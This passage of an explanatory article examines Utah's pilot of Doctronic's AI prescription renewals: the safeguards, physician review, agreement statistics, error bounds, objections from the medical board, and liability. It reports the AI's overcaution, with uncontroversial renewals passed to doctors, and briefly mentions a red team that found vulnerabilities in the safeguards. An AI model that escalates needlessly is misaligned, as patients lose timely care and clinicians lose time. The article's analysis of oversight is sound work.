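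No physician has yet left the workflow, according to the public evidence. Doctronic nevertheless advertises on its drug list that it has the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". Its chief executive, Matt Pavelle, described the arrangement more accurately in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, saying that doctors were still in the loop but the AI was doing all the work.

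### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman takes metformin for diabetes and her prescription has run out. Metformin is on the list, so she opens Doctronic's website and asks for a renewal.

| Step | What happens | Automatic refusal or escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | She acknowledges that she is dealing with an AI system and learns how the company will use her data | She cannot continue without acknowledging this |
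| Identity | An outside firm verifies who she is | Refusal, with an email address for technical support |
| Current prescription | She uploads a photo of the bottle or label, and the system reads her name, the drug and the dose | Refusal, with the same email address, if it cannot read or match them |
| Drug list | The system may renew only listed drugs | Refusal |
| Prescription history | The system checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a newer prescription | Escalation to a Utah clinician if, for example, the dose has changed |
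| Interview | The system asks about the drug's effects, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests | Escalation if her case is complex, contradictory, outside the guidelines or possibly unsafe |
| Physician's review | In Phase One, a physician checks the case | None; the physician decides |
| Pharmacy | The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system | None; the pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic physician |

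She can also ask for a physician at any point. If the system does not clear her request, she may get a free video visit. Even if it clears every request, she can renew only a limited number of times before she must see a clinician in person or by video.

Some of these steps constrain the AI system more firmly than others. The drug list and the prescription history are outside the conversation, so a well-built control could enforce them whatever the system concluded about the patient. The interview constrains it less, because the system itself asks the questions and judges whether an answer is worrying enough to escalate. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* describes a separate screen for drug interactions and allergies that uses a commercial database, but it depends on a complete list of what the patient takes. The agreement also provides for a second language model to review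 every conversation, which might catch some of the first model's errors but could misread the same answer.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on a status page titled *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that an outside team had tried to defeat the safeguards and found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented anyone from obtaining controlled drugs.

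### Legion Health's hard stops

Utah has approved a second pilot with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic. It covers only stable patients who already take certain psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. It excludes benzodiazepines, antipsychotics and controlled substances.

The Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the Legion agreement lists conditions that require immediate referral to a human clinician: suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, or a request for human review. Doctronic's agreement mostly uses general terms, such as "clinical complexity", and leaves the thresholds to the company's protocols. An inspector can more easily test whether a system escalates a patient who mentions that she is pregnant than whether it escalates every complex patient. However, Legion's referrals depend on the AI system recognising the condition, and it may miss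 suicidal thoughts that a patient describes indirectly.

Physicians must also agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with its system but doesn't set a minimum.

In its May memorandum, the office proposed more specific checks for some of the drugs Doctronic renews. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would ask about signs of bleeding, possible symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, invasive procedures, and any newly started drugs that interact with the blood thinner. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a physician. The office wanted to remove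 flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs Doctronic could renew.

### What the first nine months showed

In the first five months, the AI system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare. Physicians therefore disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals per 100 requests. In Phase One a physician can stop such a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but in Phase Two it would already have gone out. According to the office's status page, which covers an earlier period, none of the disagreements Doctronic had analysed carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

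The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained figures that Doctronic had reported to the state for January to September, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the figures. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI system completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety concerns.

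The system's excessive caution may explain part of the low completion rate. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, told the Associated Press that it often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Other patients may have failed the identity check, asked for an unlisted drug or given up.

Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. The 97% is consistent with the 13 safety disagreements. If physicians had reviewed 600 renewals and disagreed with 3%, there would have been 18 disagreements, enough to include all 13. The 13 cases are better evidence about safety than the agreement rate, which can give a needless escalation, which takes some of a doctor's time, the same weight as an unsafe renewal. Doctors often differ among themselves, but when two of them disagree with the system, it is harder to dismiss as a difference in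 style.

The company's figure has other weaknesses. The company's own physicians supplied the early data, and if they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view, some of their agreement may be deference, as in the experiment on heart sounds. The company must report adverse outcomes it learns of, but a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may never connect the damage with a renewed prescription. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state. Even if they confirm the 97%, it would be below Legion's pass mark, assuming both companies count agreement the same way.

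### What 250 or 1,250 reviewed cases can prove

If physicians reviewed 250 cases and found no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 1.2% by the rule of three, as in the invoice company's trial. If they found none in 1,250 cases, the limit would be 0.24%, which still allows up to 24 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals.

It therefore matters whether the 250 cases are per group or in total. If 250 cases are spread evenly over nine groups, each group has about 28, and 28 clean cases leave an upper limit of about 11% for each group. Even 250 cases per group could miss a problem with one drug. Apixaban is in the same group as aspirin, for example, and many safe aspirin renewals provide little evidence about apixaban.

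These limits hold only if nobody has found an error. If the 13 safety disagreements count as errors, the number to divide by the cases reviewed rises from 3 to about 20.7. The result then depends on how many renewals the physicians reviewed:

| Renewals reviewed | Upper limit with no errors | Observed rate with 13 errors | Upper limit with 13 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
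| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 2,317 | 0.13% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The first row is probably closest, since the system completed fewer than 600 renewals. The last row assumes that physicians reviewed every request.

A safety disagreement is not necessarily a serious error. If the volunteer clinicians conclude that none of the 13 renewals could have done serious harm, there might still be no serious errors on record. The state should therefore publish what was wrong in each case, which would be more useful than another agreement rate.

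The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. The agreement provides for further training the AI on clinical outcomes, so the version that works alone in Phase Three may differ from the one physicians checked. A large update would be a good reason to return to Phase One, at least for a while.

### The medical board's demand

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because doses may need adjusting and side effects or new drug interactions may have appeared. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

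The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care. They invited the board to help review the data, but objected that its members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

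The reply is a good reason not to stop Phase One, but it does not address the board's concern about what happens when it ends. Officials wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase One ends, but gave no number to define it. They also did not explain why the board that advises on medical licensing had no part in the decision to let software do licensed work. According to Perrone, five AI specialists oversaw the programme in July, and none was a doctor.

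Michelle Mello, a law professor at Stanford, warns that patients who no longer see a physician for renewals miss a chance to receive preventive care, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The agreement's limit on consecutive renewals preserves some physician visits.

### Rules and data the system cannot see

Suppose the woman who takes metformin had a blood test last month, and it showed that her kidneys, which clear the drug from her body, were working less well. Her clinic has not yet told her the result. Surescripts still shows the same drug at the same dose. She answers every question truthfully, and the system renews the prescription.

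Jaiswal and colleagues raised this kind of objection in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026. They found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Nonalgorithmic, which quotes them, cites two listed drugs that need blood tests for safe use, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure.

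The objection also weakens the evidence from Phase One. If the reviewing physician sees only the interview and the prescription history, she will probably approve the metformin too, and the case will count as agreement even though she and the AI system missed the same problem.

But a rule can escalate a case because data is missing. A control could require a recent kidney test before renewing metformin and return "unknown" if it found none. This would have caught the woman's case, but it would also send many healthy patients to a physician because their records were somewhere else.

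The office's May memorandum considered three ways to deal with health records:

- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's record from another provider or the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these, but a patient who declines both can still get the renewal after giving a reason.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

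The office recommended Option B, arguing that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. A covering doctor may approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill from their own records. The office also thought Option A would add little safety, because the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most.

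The comparison with queues is fair, because replacing a nominal review loses less than replacing a careful one. The pharmacist's emergency refill is a weaker precedent because it is a stopgap for a patient the pharmacy already knows. The office concedes that a full record is most useful in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. Its claim about the drug list is also hard to reconcile with its proposal to require laboratory results for blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

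Under Option B, the system can renew a prescription despite a missing record if the patient prefers. That seems reasonable for an allergy tablet, but Option A would be safer for metformin. The office could have chosen a different option for each drug.

### The case from access to care

Many patients would not otherwise get a careful review. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets during that time is in danger, and a $4 renewal that takes a few minutes could prevent a stroke. The office's status page also mentions reported benefits such as round-the-clock service and support for several languages.

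The office cites an estimate linking failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 U.S. deaths a year. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. According to the status page, there was no robust evidence of benefit yet because the state had planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. With fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, any benefit so far must be small.

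The access argument supports offering the service but not yet removing the physicians. Patients already get the website, the low price and the short interview while a physician reviews each case. The 2,317 requests average fewer than nine a day, so at five minutes each, one physician could review them all in about 45 minutes a day. If the service grew to 2,000 requests a day, review would take 167 hours a day, and the state would have to weigh the errors physicians catch against the patients who would have to wait or go without. It will choose better if it uses Phase One to measure how many errors physicians catch, for instance by planting errors in some requests.

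Utah is extending the approach. In October 2026 it authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, also lists a pilot in physical therapy after childbirth. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This vetting addresses part of the board's complaint about how the Doctronic pilot began.

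### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Jaiswal and colleagues point out that when a physician wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can look to a named clinician with a licence, a licensing board and a malpractice insurer. If the woman's metformin harms her in Phase Three, at least six parties could be involved.

| Party | What it may have to answer for | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Operating and monitoring the system; claims by injured patients | Its terms of service |
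| Its insurer | Paying claims that the malpractice policy covers | The policy's terms |
| The physician | Her own careless review, or a renewal in her name | The state has waived some professional discipline |
| The state | Setting aside the law and supervising the pilot | Doctronic has agreed to cover claims against the two agencies involved |
| The pharmacy | Its ordinary duties when it dispenses the drug | It sees little of the patient's history |
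| The patient | Answering the questions accurately | She may not know what matters |

Doctronic has the clearest responsibility, because the agreement makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. Utah waived only its own power to enforce certain licensing rules, so injured patients keep whatever legal remedies they had. But Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable for errors by such systems, mostly because no one has brought the question to them.

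The terms of service could make those remedies hard to use. When the office reviewed them in May, the terms excluded liability for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would normally be $200. The office proposed that none of these provisions apply to AI renewals. A State of Utah presentation lists updated liability terms among the pilot's improvements. But Jaiswal and colleagues reported in August that the terms denied a physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, which would rule out a class action like the one over Robodebt.

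A prescription needs a named prescriber even if no physician has looked at it. The state's licensing division has agreed not to discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, as long as she does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. This waiver protects her from discipline for a decision she did not make, but she seems to lose that protection if she calls the patient to ask about kidney problems. It could therefore discourage the kind of question that would catch an error. It also does not protect her from a lawsuit, whether or not she contacts the patient.

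The injured woman would also need evidence. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point, but exempts its AI system from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. She has no clear right to see the log, which might show that the system never requested a kidney test. Utah could fix this by requiring Doctronic to give each patient the record of her renewal and to accept liability for the system's errors, as a clinic does for its physicians' errors.
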